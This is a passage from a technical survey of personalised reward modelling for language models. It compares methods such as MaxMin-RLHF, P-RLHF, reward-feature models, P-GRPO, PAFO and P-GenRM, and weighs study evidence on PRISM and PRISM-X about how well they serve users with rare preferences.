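The pooled reward predicted doctoral-level users' choices slightly worse than guessing would, even with only two school-level users for every doctoral-level one, so a group doesn't have to be rare for a pooled reward to serve it poorly.

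The gain from MaxMin-RLHF is less certain. It learned its groups from an even mix of users, so the fairest comparison is with the first row, where the doctoral-level win rate was 8 points lower. Two similar tests with other pairs of groups showed gains of 2 and 3 points. Each win rate comes from about 50 prompts, so its margin of error is roughly 14 points.

MaxMin-RLHF also produces only one assistant for all users. In a smaller experiment, 80% of simulated users wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while 20% wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF satisfied both groups by writing short, positive reviews. Those preferences were compatible, but no single answer suits both a child and a doctoral student who ask the same question.

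Another difficulty is that the maximin rule compares rewards between groups, so its result, like distortion, depends on a zero point that choices can't reveal. Take the earlier 80/20 case, where the majority prefer A by 0.1 and the minority prefer B by 1.0, and ignore the KL penalty. If everyone's less preferred answer is worth 0, the rule gives A 91% of the time, because the majority get at most 0.1 and so are worse off under most mixes of the two answers. If the majority instead value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, the rule gives B 91% of the time.

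### Reweighting towards the group with the highest loss

Comparing prediction errors avoids this problem. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO to minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest loss, where loss measures how badly the model predicts a group's choices. The method's abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm in which a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt.

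In the group-robust method, each group of people has a weight. After each update, the algorithm in effect multiplies that weight by e^(s × loss), where s is a step size, and rescales the weights so they add up to 1. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.4, and s is 1. The first group's weight rises to 57% after one round and 95% after ten. In practice, that group's loss should fall as training concentrates on it, and the weights then change more slowly.

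A high loss can also come from people choosing noisily. Even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.33 on a group that picks its favourite answer 90% of the time, and 0.67 on a group that picks its favourite 60% of the time. The weight would therefore keep moving to the second group even when the model had nothing left to learn about it.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small open model. It improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-served country. The approach gave more weight to the second and fifth groups. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, and Japan had the most data of the five. The base model was already worse at predicting these two groups' answers, so extra data alone might not have helped.

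The test treated the most popular option in each country as the preferred answer, so the training data excluded the views of people who disagreed with most of their compatriots. The prompt also named the group, so the model could give different answers for different countries but would need each user's country as input. Ramesh and colleagues warn that focusing on the worst-performing group can lower average performance, and that the method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

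### A learned vector for each user

Group methods do little for someone whose needs differ from those of their own group. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) give a simple argument for fitting the reward to each user. If people split 51 to 49 over two answers, an assistant that can't distinguish between users can please at most 51% of them, while one that can could satisfy everyone.

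One way to personalize a language model is to learn separate vectors, or lists of numbers, for each user. Language models convert every token of a request into a vector before processing it. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called P-RLHF, which also learns a short sequence of extra vectors for each user during training, ten in two of the experiments. The system places these before the request, and the model processes them as it would the vectors for tokens, although they don't correspond to real words.

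In the simplest version, the vectors for user u are

e_u = e₀ + o_u

where everyone shares e₀ and the offset o_u belongs to one person. Another version builds each user's vectors from a weighted mix of 10 or 100 common patterns, which requires fewer numbers per user. The training objective is a version of DPO with two parts. One predicts each choice with the user's own vectors, and the other predicts the same choice with e₀ alone, so that e₀ comes to represent what the raters have in common.

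A new user has no offset, so the assistant uses e₀ and answers roughly as a model trained with ordinary DPO would. It can also use a description of the new user, if there is one. But an expert who has provided neither choices nor a description gets the typical rater's answer.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten raters whose preferences they had replaced with simulated ones. Seven always preferred the longer of two summaries and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. The researchers count this as correct behaviour, because always preferring the shorter text literally implies liking an empty one best. But a real reader who keeps choosing the shorter summary wants a short summary rather than an empty one. Comparisons between reasonable answers don't show where a preference stops, so optimisation can go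 well past that point.

Another test of P-RLHF used PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with 1,500 people. P-RLHF's answers won 62% to 66% of comparisons against answers from an ordinary DPO model given the same user descriptions. GPT-4o judged the comparisons by role-playing each user. Ties counted as wins for both sides, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

### Inferring the user from past choices

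Variational preference learning, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), can handle a new person without further training. An encoder network takes some of the person's past comparisons, including which answer they picked in each, and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, which summarises what the person seems to like. The reward model then scores answers with z as an extra input, r(x, y, z).

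Training adjusts the encoder and the reward model together to maximise

expected log-probability of the person's choices given z − k × KL(q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z))

The distribution q is the encoder's estimate for this person, p is a fixed starting distribution shared by everyone, and k sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps q close to p unless the person's choices provide evidence for a different estimate. A person with only one or two recorded choices therefore gets a vague estimate, and someone with a longer, consistent record gets a sharper one.

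The encoder learned from particular raters, so it should work best for newcomers who resemble some of them. According to Barreto and colleagues, the original experiments measured accuracy only on new comparisons by people already in the training data. They tested their own method similarly and got almost the same result, 61.6% against 61.5%.

### A few weights on shared features

The method they propose, the reward-feature model, separates what can vary between answers from how much each person cares about it. For a prompt x, an answer y and a user u, the reward is

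r(x, y, u) = w_u · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of features of the answer, which is the same for every user, and w_u is a list of weights belonging to one user. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(u prefers A to B) = σ(w_u · (φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)))

Nobody has to name the features, because they are learned from choices labelled with anonymous rater numbers. Training adjusts both a large network that computes φ and a few weights for each rater until the formula predicts the choices well. For a new person, the developer freezes φ and fits only that person's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution that a computer can find quickly.

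Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same structure and call the features base reward functions. They fit a new user's weights from ten answers, and in their human evaluation the personalised replies beat GPT-4o's default replies 67% of the time. *LoRe* (2025) calls the approach low-rank reward modelling. The name comes from a table of rewards with a row for each user and a column for each answer. If eight features are enough, every reward in the table can be computed from eight numbers for the user and eight for the answer.

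A related method learns prototypes, or typical users, from the data and models each person's ideal answer as a mixture of the prototypes' ideals, with shares that add up to 100%. Barreto and colleagues point out that no mixture can represent a person whose ideal lies outside the prototypes' range. For example, if the most technical prototype wants a depth of 1, the method can't represent a user who wants a depth of 2. Free weights don't have this limit, which matters for a user more extreme than every rater.

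Unconstrained weights can also be negative, so a user's reward could in principle penalize truthfulness. Barreto and colleagues suggest that developers limit the features or the weights to keep the model in line with widely shared ethical norms and scientific consensus.

### Placing a new expert user

Suppose a reward model has learned two features, brevity and technical depth. The average rater likes long, simple answers and has weights of (−0.5, −0.5). A kidney specialist who wants short, technical answers begins using the assistant, and the developer asks for a few comparisons. The specialist's weights w are the ones that maximise

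Σ log σ(w · d) − ½ ‖w − w₀‖²

The sum runs over the comparisons, d is the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, and w₀ is the average rater's weights. The second term penalizes the squared distance from w₀. Without it, a few perfectly consistent choices would push the weights towards infinity. In each comparison below, answers that differ in a feature differ by 2 points. The last column is the predicted chance that the specialist prefers a short, technical answer to a long, simple one.

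| What the specialist chose | Brevity weight | Depth weight | Chance of preferring short and technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | −0.50 | −0.50 | 12% |
| The more technical of two equally long answers | −0.50 | 0.25 | 38% |
| The shorter of two equally technical answers | 0.25 | 0.25 | 73% |
| A long technical answer over a short simple one | −0.01 | 0.53 | 74% |
| Again, the shorter of two equally technical answers | 0.28 | 0.62 | 86% |

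Four choices are enough to reverse the prediction. In the third, the specialist accepts a long answer to get a technical one, showing that depth matters more to them than brevity. This lowers the brevity weight, and the next choice raises it again.

The comparisons have to be well chosen, though. If the specialist had only compared short technical answers with long simple ones, the two weights would have risen together, and it would have been unclear which quality the specialist cared about. A real model may also have 32 or more features with no obvious meaning, and people make mistakes, so four comparisons would rarely be enough.

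*PerSPL* (2026) tries to learn more from a small number of choices. A reward model predicts how each user would judge answers in a large, shared, unlabelled pool, and the model is then trained on the real and predicted judgements together. This saves the user effort, but if the first few predictions for an unusual user match a typical user's preferences instead, training on them could reinforce the mistake.

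Accuracy for new users varies a lot between methods. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines shared features with a variational estimate of each user. On the paper's most diverse set of simulated users, this method predicted 95.1% of new users' choices correctly. Shenfeld and colleagues' method predicted 94.4% for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users. An ordinary reward model, which scores answers the same way for everyone, reached 90.5% on new users. Even in this set, users must have agreed about most answers, since a single set of scores predicted nine choices in ten.

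### What the raters must differ on

Shared features can only be learned from raters who disagree in useful ways. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, states this as a condition on the raters' weights, which must span every direction in the feature space that could change which answer is best. To test a set of raters, imagine that the learned features are wrong by an amount g(x, y). The raters' choices can expose the error only if

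average over raters and answers of (w_u · g(x, y))² > 0

Suppose every rater's weights on brevity and depth are some multiple of (1, 1), so that anyone who likes brevity likes depth equally. If a model scores an answer 1 point too high on brevity and 1 point too low on depth, the two errors cancel for every rater. Then w_u · g is zero, and no number of their comparisons would reveal the fault. The model would still choose answers badly for a specialist who cares only about depth. A single rater with weights such as (1, −1) would be enough to expose the error.

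Kang proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient for learning at the best possible rate. If it holds, a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate has a limited total loss from wrong recommendations, however long it runs. If it fails, the total loss under any method in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The theorem assumes a fixed set of users and a clear best answer for each, so it does not cover newcomers who differ from everyone in that set.

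Suppose such a newcomer is blind and needs answers without tables, but no rater cared about tables either way. The training data then gives the model no basis for learning a feature for tables. If two answers differ only in that one has a table, φ is the same for both, and the model predicts a 50% chance that the user prefers either one, whatever weights it gives the user. If answers with tables also tend to be longer, the model may attribute the user's choices to a preference for short answers and start cutting useful detail. More comparisons from this user wouldn't help, because the features stay frozen while the developer fits the weights.

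In experiments by Barreto and colleagues, the benefit of fitting a reward model to new users depended on the mix of raters. They simulated 120 raters who judged answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. When each rater cared mainly about one of these, the raters agreed on most pairs, and fitting weights to three new users brought little benefit for two of them but clearly helped the third, whose preferences were least like the raters'. They then replaced the raters with groups whose preferences were opposite. An ordinary reward model did no better than guessing, because the opposing choices cancelled out, while the shared-feature model predicted new users' choices about as well as before.

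Recruiting more raters of the same kind would therefore add little. A developer who wants features that matter to nephrologists or screen-reader users needs at least some raters who care about those features, and needs to keep their choices in the data. Filtering out pairs on which raters disagree, as HelpSteer3-Preference did, removes some of the evidence this method depends on.

### Examples in the prompt and small updates at use

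A language model might be able to infer a person's taste by reading some of their past choices. This approach, called in-context learning, needs no user-specific weights or encoder. Barreto and colleagues gave two large models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, ten comparisons from each of three simulated users and asked them to predict further choices. The shared-feature model, built on a network with only 2 billion parameters, did better for two of the users and about equally well for the third.

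Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found a likely reason. They trained reward models that take a user's past comparisons as input, then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons. The swapped record describes a person with opposite tastes, so the predictions should have reversed, but 86% of the previously correct ones stayed the same.

Removing the record sharply lowered the models' accuracy on the training data, so they were using it. They seem to have relied on other clues in it, such as which questions the person had asked. That could serve an expert poorly, because a nephrologist and the parent of a child on dialysis may ask similar questions, and the main evidence that they want different answers is which answers they choose.

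The proposed fix, called P-TTT, writes the choices into a small part of the model at the moment of use. For each past comparison, the model computes a vector k⁺ that summarises the chosen answer and a vector k⁻ that summarises the rejected one. It then changes one of its weight matrices, W, as follows:

W_new = W + s × v × (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The vector v comes from the part of the model that produces the reward and points towards higher scores, and s is a step size. After the update, a new answer tends to score higher if its summary resembles those of the chosen answers and lower if it resembles those of the rejected ones. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the change, so the update depends on the labels as well as the answers. The update takes little compute because the formula gives it directly, without the repeated error correction of normal training. P-TTT was up to 5.85 percentage points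 more accurate than the best earlier methods.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, give a mathematical reason why inferring preferences from past choices can fail. They study a simplified one-layer model that averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected answers, then applies a fixed linear rule to that average. If the two answers always differ by 1 point on a single feature, the averages for people who give that feature weights of 1, 2 and 4 are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. The averages level off because they cannot exceed 1, the value for someone who always chooses the same way. A linear rule that is right for the first person would therefore estimate the others' weights at 1.6 and 2.1 instead of 2 and 4, underestimating the strongest preferences even with unlimited examples.

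Sun and colleagues' proof is too narrow to support their conclusion that even expressive models can't adapt to unseen people from binary choices alone. Given enough of the same choices, logistic regression can recover the right weights, so the missing accuracy comes from the simplified model, not the data.

They show that adding response time corrects the error, since people tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they have a weak one. But reading speed also affects response time. Someone working in a second language or listening to a screen reader might look indifferent because they needed longer to get through two answers.

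### How a personal reward changes the answers

All of these methods produce a score, which the developer must then get an assistant to act on. The simplest way is reranking, also called best-of-n. The assistant writes several answers to a request, and the user sees the one with the highest personal reward. Barreto and colleagues did this with 40 candidates per request and weights fitted from 30 comparisons. In 66% of the cases that weren't ties, one simulated user got a better answer than an ordinary reward model would have picked. They scored answers on simple properties, such as length and the number of adjectives, so they could calculate exactly which answer each user would prefer.

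*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reranks 64 candidate texts and finds that a ranker that needs no labelled comparisons from the user can match variational preference learning. The paper measures success by how much the chosen text overlaps with a reference text, which isn't quite the same as whether the user likes it.

Reranking can only select from what the assistant writes. In the earlier example, 10% of the starting model's answers were in an expert style, and optimisation reduced that share. The table shows the chance that at least one of 40 candidates is in that style.

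| Share of answers in the expert style | Chance that 40 candidates include one |
|---|---|
| 10% (starting model) | 98.5% |
| 3.9% (λ = 1) | 80% |
| 1.5% (λ = 0.5) | 45% |
| 0.0005% (λ = 0.1) | 0.02% |

A personal reward that ranks the expert style first is nearly useless if training on pooled preferences has already removed that style from the model's answers. Developers could avoid this by drawing candidate answers from an earlier version of the model or by asking the model for varied answers.

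Another option, reward-guided decoding, steers the assistant while it writes. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Reward-guided decoding multiplies each probability by e^(v/λ), where v estimates the personal reward the finished answer would earn if it continued with that token. This can produce answers that would hardly ever appear among 40 ordinary candidates, but it takes more computation, and the reward model has to judge unfinished text. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method depends on a reward model that captures the user's preferences accurately at the time of use.

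Their own method changes the assistant through training. It modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization, the GRPO in which a group is a set of answers. For each prompt, the standard algorithm generates several answers and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of these answers) / standard deviation of these rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The personalised version, P-GRPO, replaces the mean and standard deviation used to calculate the advantage with those of all past rewards for users with similar preferences.

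Suppose rewards for one cluster of users have averaged 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If three new answers earn 0.29, 0.30 and 0.31, the standard algorithm gives them advantages of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. It would give the same advantages to answers that earned 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. P-GRPO gives −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in the first case and 2, 3 and 4 in the second. P-GRPO therefore gives little weight to trivial differences and strongly reinforces answers that are unusually good for these users. However, an easy prompt can make all three answers look unusually good, even the worst.

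Apple's P-GRPO paper argues that standard GRPO favours majority preferences because some users, such as those who want highly technical answers, consistently yield lower rewards. The paper's formulas only partly support this. Each set of answers is for one prompt and one kind of user, so the standard algorithm never compares a specialist's rewards with a typical user's. It does lose information about whether a whole set of answers was good or bad by that specialist's usual standard.

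In the main test of P-GRPO, a model had to pick the next film a person would watch from four options. The model trained with P-GRPO was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 63.8% for standard GRPO. Other tests rewarded the model for writing text that resembled real book reviews or descriptions of songs, so none of the tests measured how well a chat assistant answers specialists' questions. P-GRPO also requires each user's cluster label during training. In the film test, an algorithm sorted about 6,000 people into clusters by the similarity of their profiles. With only about ten clusters, a person with rare tastes would usually share one with people who want something else.

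## Whether personalised rewards help people with rare preferences

A personalised reward model can be accurate on average but predict a small group's preferences poorly. Researchers therefore have to measure accuracy separately for people with rare preferences to learn whether personalisation helps them.

### How much room a dataset leaves

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, all with the small open model Llama 2 7B. They first asked how much each dataset could reward personalisation at all. Their measure, the room for personalisation, is

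room = how consistently people repeat their own choices − accuracy of one reward model for everyone

One reward model is enough if everybody agrees, and even a model built for one person can't predict erratic choices. Dong and colleagues treat the rate at which people repeat their own choices as the upper limit on a model's accuracy, though the true limit is slightly higher. Someone who picks their favourite answer 90% of the time makes the same choice twice in only 82% of cases, but a model that always predicted their favourite would be right 90% of the time.

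| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% disagree with the majority | How often the majority vote matches each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| TL;DR | 5 real raters | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The P-SOUPS users have opposite preferences by design, such as for expert or simple answers, and their choices are always consistent. A majority vote matches those choices little more than half the time, so personalisation could improve accuracy by over 40 percentage points. The TL;DR raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. Nobody measured how consistent they were, but Dong and colleagues doubt that people exceed 90%, which would limit the possible improvement to between 3 and 9 points.

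In line with this pattern, personalisation raised accuracy most on P-SOUPS, where the best and worst methods differed by as much as 36%. On TL;DR, all the methods did about equally well except one, which showed a language model some of the user's past choices and did little better than guessing. The TL;DR raters, the only real people in the study, therefore had the least to gain from personalisation, although summaries of short posts probably give people less to disagree about than a chat assistant's answers do.

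### A user whom the majority outvotes

Dong and colleagues count a user as a minority user if the majority vote matches the user's choices less than half the time. One of the eight Personal-LLM users qualifies, with a match rate of 33%. These users are existing reward models that stand in for people, and this one often ranks answers differently from the other seven.

An ordinary reward model failed to capture this user's preferences, but training a separate reward model for each user preserved them. P-RLHF, which trains one shared network and a vector for each user, preserved them only partly, even though it had the highest average accuracy on all three datasets, up to 6% above the separate models. Dong and colleagues also rate variational preference learning as failing to protect minority users, along with group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains an extra network to predict people's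 choices from a few examples.

Separate models need a lot of data. The ones Dong and colleagues used as their upper bound for new users were trained on about 100,000 comparisons. A person making one comparison a minute for eight hours a day would need about 200 days to supply that many.

They also tested how well each method performed with 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from a new user. GPO did best by a wide margin and came close to the upper bound within that range. Borrowing the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the ordinary one. But GPO adapts quickly because it has learned how other users' choices correlate, and it served the minority user badly. A new user with common tastes may need only a few dozen comparisons, but it is unknown how many a user with rare tastes would need.

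### The cost in safety and reasoning

A reward model that learns one person's tastes can lose other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained in safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. They then ran RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. Safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. They fell substantially for the simulated users of P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM but stayed largely stable for the TL;DR raters.

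This "personalization tax" is plausible because choices about tone or depth don't train a model to keep preferring safe answers or valid proofs, and further training can overwrite what it learned earlier. Some of the loss may be ordinary forgetting, which developers could reduce by mixing general comparisons into the personal ones. The test measured reward models rather than finished assistants, which may have other safeguards.

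Still, the scores fell on the datasets where personalisation had the most to change. If that holds more widely, users whose preferences are furthest from the norm would be most at risk of getting an assistant that fits their preferences better but is less reliable. For example, a nephrologist who wants terse answers still needs a reward model that penalises wrong doses.

### Why common tastes still come first

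A larger simulation shows the same weakness in personalised methods. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 users from Personal-LLM data, each with a different weighting of ten reward models. They calculated how often the other 99 users would agree with each user's choices, and called the 15 users with the least agreement the minority. In a second dataset, DSP, 500 simulated users each wanted one style of answer. Of these users, 60% wanted academic answers, 25% wanted business answers, and 5% each wanted literary, entertaining and ordinary answers.

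The table shows how often each method predicted users' choices correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational preference learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority users | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
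| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

On Personal-LLM, two personalisation methods were less accurate for users with minority preferences than a reward model that made the same predictions for all users. GPO's accuracy of 34% is well below chance, so it must often have predicted the opposite of what these users wanted.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap to the training data, since training reduces the total error over everyone's comparisons. In the Personal-LLM test, majority users supplied 1,700 of the 2,000 training comparisons. Their choices also tended to agree, so they changed the shared network in a consistent direction, while the minority's 300 comparisons had a weaker and less consistent effect. A user's vector lets the network treat that user differently, but the network has to learn how to use the vector from the same unbalanced data.

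The method they propose, also called PAFO, has three steps. It first trains a personalised reward model on everyone, which becomes the specialist for the majority. It then trains copies of this model further on each minority group's choices, to produce a specialist for each group. Finally, it combines the specialists through distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others. The combined model starts as a copy of a minority specialist and trains on all users to minimise

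α × error on the user's actual choices + (1 − α) × mismatch with the specialist for the user's group

The mismatch is measured by comparing the specialist's probabilities with the combined model's. If the specialist gives an answer an 80% chance of winning, the combined model learns to give it an 80% chance too. Developers need to know which group each user belongs to during training but not afterwards.

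In one DSP example, a user who liked literary answers asked for three things a person needs for a successful job hunt. The personalised model without distillation scored an answer in rhyme 3.77 points below a businesslike list, which implies a 2% chance that this user would prefer the rhyme. PAFO scored the rhyme 0.66 points above the list, which implies a 66% chance.

Distillation kept only part of what the specialists had learned. On Personal-LLM, the minority specialist predicted 86.7% of the minority's choices, 16 points more than the model it started from, and PAFO kept fewer than 5 of those points. The specialist alone would serve the majority poorly, since it predicted only 74.5% of their choices. But the models had trained on the same users they were tested on, so a developer would already know each user's group and could send them to the right specialist. That would need more storage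 and wouldn't help new users.

PAFO's lead over a much simpler remedy is also small. Giving minority users' comparisons 10% to 30% more weight raised accuracy for those users to 73.3%, or 220 correct predictions out of 300, compared with 225 for PAFO. PAFO's advantage is clearer on DSP, where the extra weight lowered the majority's score by 2 points relative to P-RLHF, while PAFO did not lower it.

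### How simulated minorities differ from real ones

In DSP, people who want ordinary answers are a minority and people who want academic prose are the majority because the researchers set the proportions that way. This is a fair test of what happens when a preference has few training examples, but it provides little evidence about which preferences are rare among real users.

Minority users in Personal-LLM would also usually have had several near-copies in the training data. With the settings Zhao and colleagues chose, nearly every simulated user puts almost all their weight on a single reward model, so the 100 users have only about ten distinct tastes between them. A real user with a rare need, such as a blind user who needs answers without tables, might have no near-copies in the training data.

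Simulated users also make unusually clear, error-free choices. Zhao and colleagues had each Personal-LLM user compare the answer they liked best out of eight with the one they liked least, and the simulated user never made a mistake. Real raters often compare two answers of similar quality and sometimes misread one. Finally, identifying the minority required every simulated user's opinion of every other user's comparisons, data that developers don't have for real people. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check their results with people.

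### What 1,500 people rated in PRISM

The main test with real people uses PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected in late 2023 and describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including two samples of about 300 people that roughly match the British and American populations. Participants described themselves and how they wanted an AI model to behave, then held up to six conversations with 21 language models. Two conversations could be about anything, two were about the participant's values and two were about something controversial.

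Each participant wrote an opening message, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model. Participants gave 68,371 ratings in total. The researchers told the models to keep answers within 50 words so that length would not sway the ratings. PRISM therefore can't show much about users who want long technical explanations.

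Participants did not rate a common set of answers, because they wrote their own messages and the models wrote new answers to each. Researchers therefore can't take a majority vote on each pair of answers or count how many others share a person's choice, as they can with simulated users. Two people's ratings may differ because they asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues did find small clusters of nearly identical questions, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when the question was the same.

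Participants also differed in which model they liked. In the American sample, the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others picked at random.

Newer datasets address some of these limits. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in the Community Alignment dataset, and that 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which gives a personalised reward model more data from each person. *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards the West and lacking diversity in values. Its own dataset also covers several countries, with about 18,000 rows each for India and Brazil.

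### How well reward models predict real choices

In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested personalised reward models on 720 PRISM participants. An earlier team had selected these people because their data seemed challenging and suitable for personalisation, so the test should favour personalised methods. P-GenRM is a language model that reads three of a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want, writes a weighted list of criteria for the current question and scores each answer against that list.

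| Reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Correct predictions on PRISM |
|---|---|
| GPO | 57.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 58.3% |
| Ordinary reward model | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 65.3% |

P-GenRM was 2 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary reward model, which ignores who the user is. That is one extra correct prediction in every 50. The older personalised methods were 5 to 6 points less accurate than the ordinary model. Averaging 24 separate scorings per answer raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 68.1%, but required more computation.

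Some of the 2 points may come from P-GenRM reasoning in writing before it scores, which the ordinary reward model doesn't do, rather than from knowing the user. But P-GenRM's accuracy clearly depends on the user's history. On a similar set of 131 Arena users, it was right 72.7% of the time with three past choices and 59.8% with only one, while the ordinary reward model scored 67.2%.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether P-GenRM was less accurate for small groups. They sorted the PRISM data into 50 groups of 18 to 930 comparisons, based on the preferences P-GenRM had inferred. When every group counted equally, P-GenRM's accuracy was 65.2%, almost the same as its ordinary average. Under the same weighting, the accuracy of a larger standard reward model, with 70 billion parameters, fell from 63.4% to 60.6%, so it must have done worse on the smaller groups.

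This is the best evidence so far that a personalised reward can help less common kinds of real user, and the gain of over 4 points is more than twice the gain in the plain average. The evidence is still limited, because P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% between groups, and a group with 18 comparisons has a margin of error of about 22 points. The groups also depend on the model's own descriptions of people. If it mistakes someone with an unusual need for a typical user, that person goes into a typical group, and the group's average hides the model's errors for them.

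P-GenRM can also use the preferences of similar users. Adding eight similar users to sixteen scorings based on the user's own choices helped, but adding sixteen lowered accuracy from 66.7% to 64.6%. Using eight similar users alone gave 57.7% accuracy. So even for this population, other people's preferences were a poor substitute for the user's own choices, and someone with rare preferences has fewer similar users to draw on.

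To isolate unusual preferences, *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for each country and tests it on the PRISM choices from that country that contradict a global reward model. The global model scores zero on these choices by construction, and even random guessing would get half of them right. A high score on them is therefore meaningful only if the country's model stays accurate on the country's other choices, which is why the study also reports results for the full test set.

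### Whether people preferred the resulting answers

Predicting someone's choices is useful only if it leads to answers they like better. Zhang and colleagues used P-GenRM to train an assistant based on Llama 3.1 8B, and its average rating for personal fit rose from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5. But those ratings came from three language models, which may not be reliable judges of personalisation.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had three outside annotators compare generic answers with answers adapted to facts about real chatbot users. The annotators rated 54.6% of the adapted answers no better than the generic ones. Every language model that judged the same answers rated the adapted ones more highly than the annotators did. Some of these models gave higher ratings to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest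 in machine learning", whether or not the content had changed. However, the annotators were not the users themselves.

Other recent tests also didn't have real users judge the answers meant for them. *COPE* (2026) trained a personalised assistant with simulated users. One annotator, working from a description of each user, compared 204 pairs of answers and preferred the new method's in 120 and a rival's in 36, with 48 ties. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) starts from questions that real people asked online, but it generates its better and worse answers from written criteria for each question, so the people who asked never chose between them.

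In the strongest test, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited PRISM participants back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries returned. The researchers had trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B on all participants' PRISM choices with ordinary DPO, and another with P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each participant. Participants talked to both models without knowing which was which, alongside the original Llama and a version whose prompt described the participant.

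| Model | Share of first choices after one answer | Rating compared with the original Llama, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 22.0% | – |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Trained with a vector for each person | 31.8% | +5.8 |

The fourth model received the remaining first choices. Three quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on the pooled choices, and the personal vector added about 1.5 points. When participants ranked the models after longer conversations, the difference between the two trained models was too small to distinguish from chance.

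Among PRISM-X participants who chose one of the two trained models, only about 53% chose the personalised one. The original P-RLHF experiments, where GPT-4o stood in for the participants, found much higher win rates of 62% to 66%, with ties counted as wins. The experiments also differ in other ways.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each of the returning participants. On average, it put the four models in nearly the right order, but it identified a participant's favourite model only 40% of the time even when it read their actual conversations. Guessing would give 25%. When it held its own conversations, the figure fell to 32%, and it ranked whichever model came first in its instructions as best 45% of the time. The simulated participants also resembled one another far more than the real ones did, so a method that works for simulated participants has had little exposure to unusual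 people.

Participants' ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Some of the errors in predicting PRISM choices must therefore come from participants' inconsistency, which leaves less room for personalisation to improve predictions than the gap between 65% and 100% suggests.

### Flattery in the trained models

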